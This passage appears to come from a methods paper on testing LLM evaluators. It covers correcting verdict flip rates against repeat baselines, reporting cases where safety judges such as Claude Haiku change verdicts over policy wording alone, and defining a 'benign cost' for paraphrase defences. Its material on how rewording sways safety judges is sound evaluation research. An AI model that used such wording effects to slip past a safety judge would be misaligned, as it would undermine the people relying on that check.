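Some verdicts would flip without any rewrite. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that GPT-4o-mini's flip rate as an evaluator ranges from 0% to 46%, depending on the question. The test therefore needs a third condition, in which the evaluator grades the original text again. For example, if 18% of verdicts flip after a rewrite and 12% flip on a repeat, only about 6 points are due to the rewrite. *JudgeSense* (2026) makes a similar correction when it tests changes to the evaluator's own prompt, subtracting the agreement between identical repeats from the agreement after rewording. Even after this correction, rewording reduced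 agreement almost everywhere across 25 evaluators and four tasks.

Some flips are also correct. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) distinguishes flips explained by a real change from unreasonable ones. In one unreasonable flip, Claude Haiku judged an action unsafe when the policy used the words "must not" but safe when it used "is prohibited from". In a correct flip, GPT-5.4-mini changed its verdict on a borderline email when the policy became more lenient.

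An evaluator that always gave the same verdict would never flip, so the test should also include pairs where the verdict ought to change. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), which is unrelated to the MT-Bench paper, used answers written to satisfy or violate a grading criterion. Qwen2.5-7B's verdict changed in the right direction in only 37.7% of 493 pairs, stayed the same in 44.4%, and changed in the wrong direction in 17.8%.

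Essays and translations have no answer key, so the test needs people to grade the original and the rewritten text without knowing which is which. Ideally, no grader should score both versions of the same text. Suppose graders give a translation 5 out of 10 before paraphrasing and 7 after, while the evaluator's score rises from 5 to 7.5. The paraphraser then improved the text by 2 points, and the remaining half point is the effect of the new wording on the evaluator.

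Which of these counts as harm depends on what the grade is for. If the platform will publish the paraphrased version, only the half point is an error. If it is grading the translator, the full 2.5 points are an error, because the translator's work deserved a 5. For that purpose, the benign cost is the increase in the evaluator's distance from the human grade of the original:

benign cost = average |J(rewritten) − H(original)| − average |J(original) − H(original)|

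where J is the evaluator's score and H is the human grade. For this translation, the cost is 2.5 − 0 = 2.5 points. A defence that kept the evaluator's scores perfectly stable would have a cost of zero, and one that happened to correct the evaluator's mistakes would have a negative cost.
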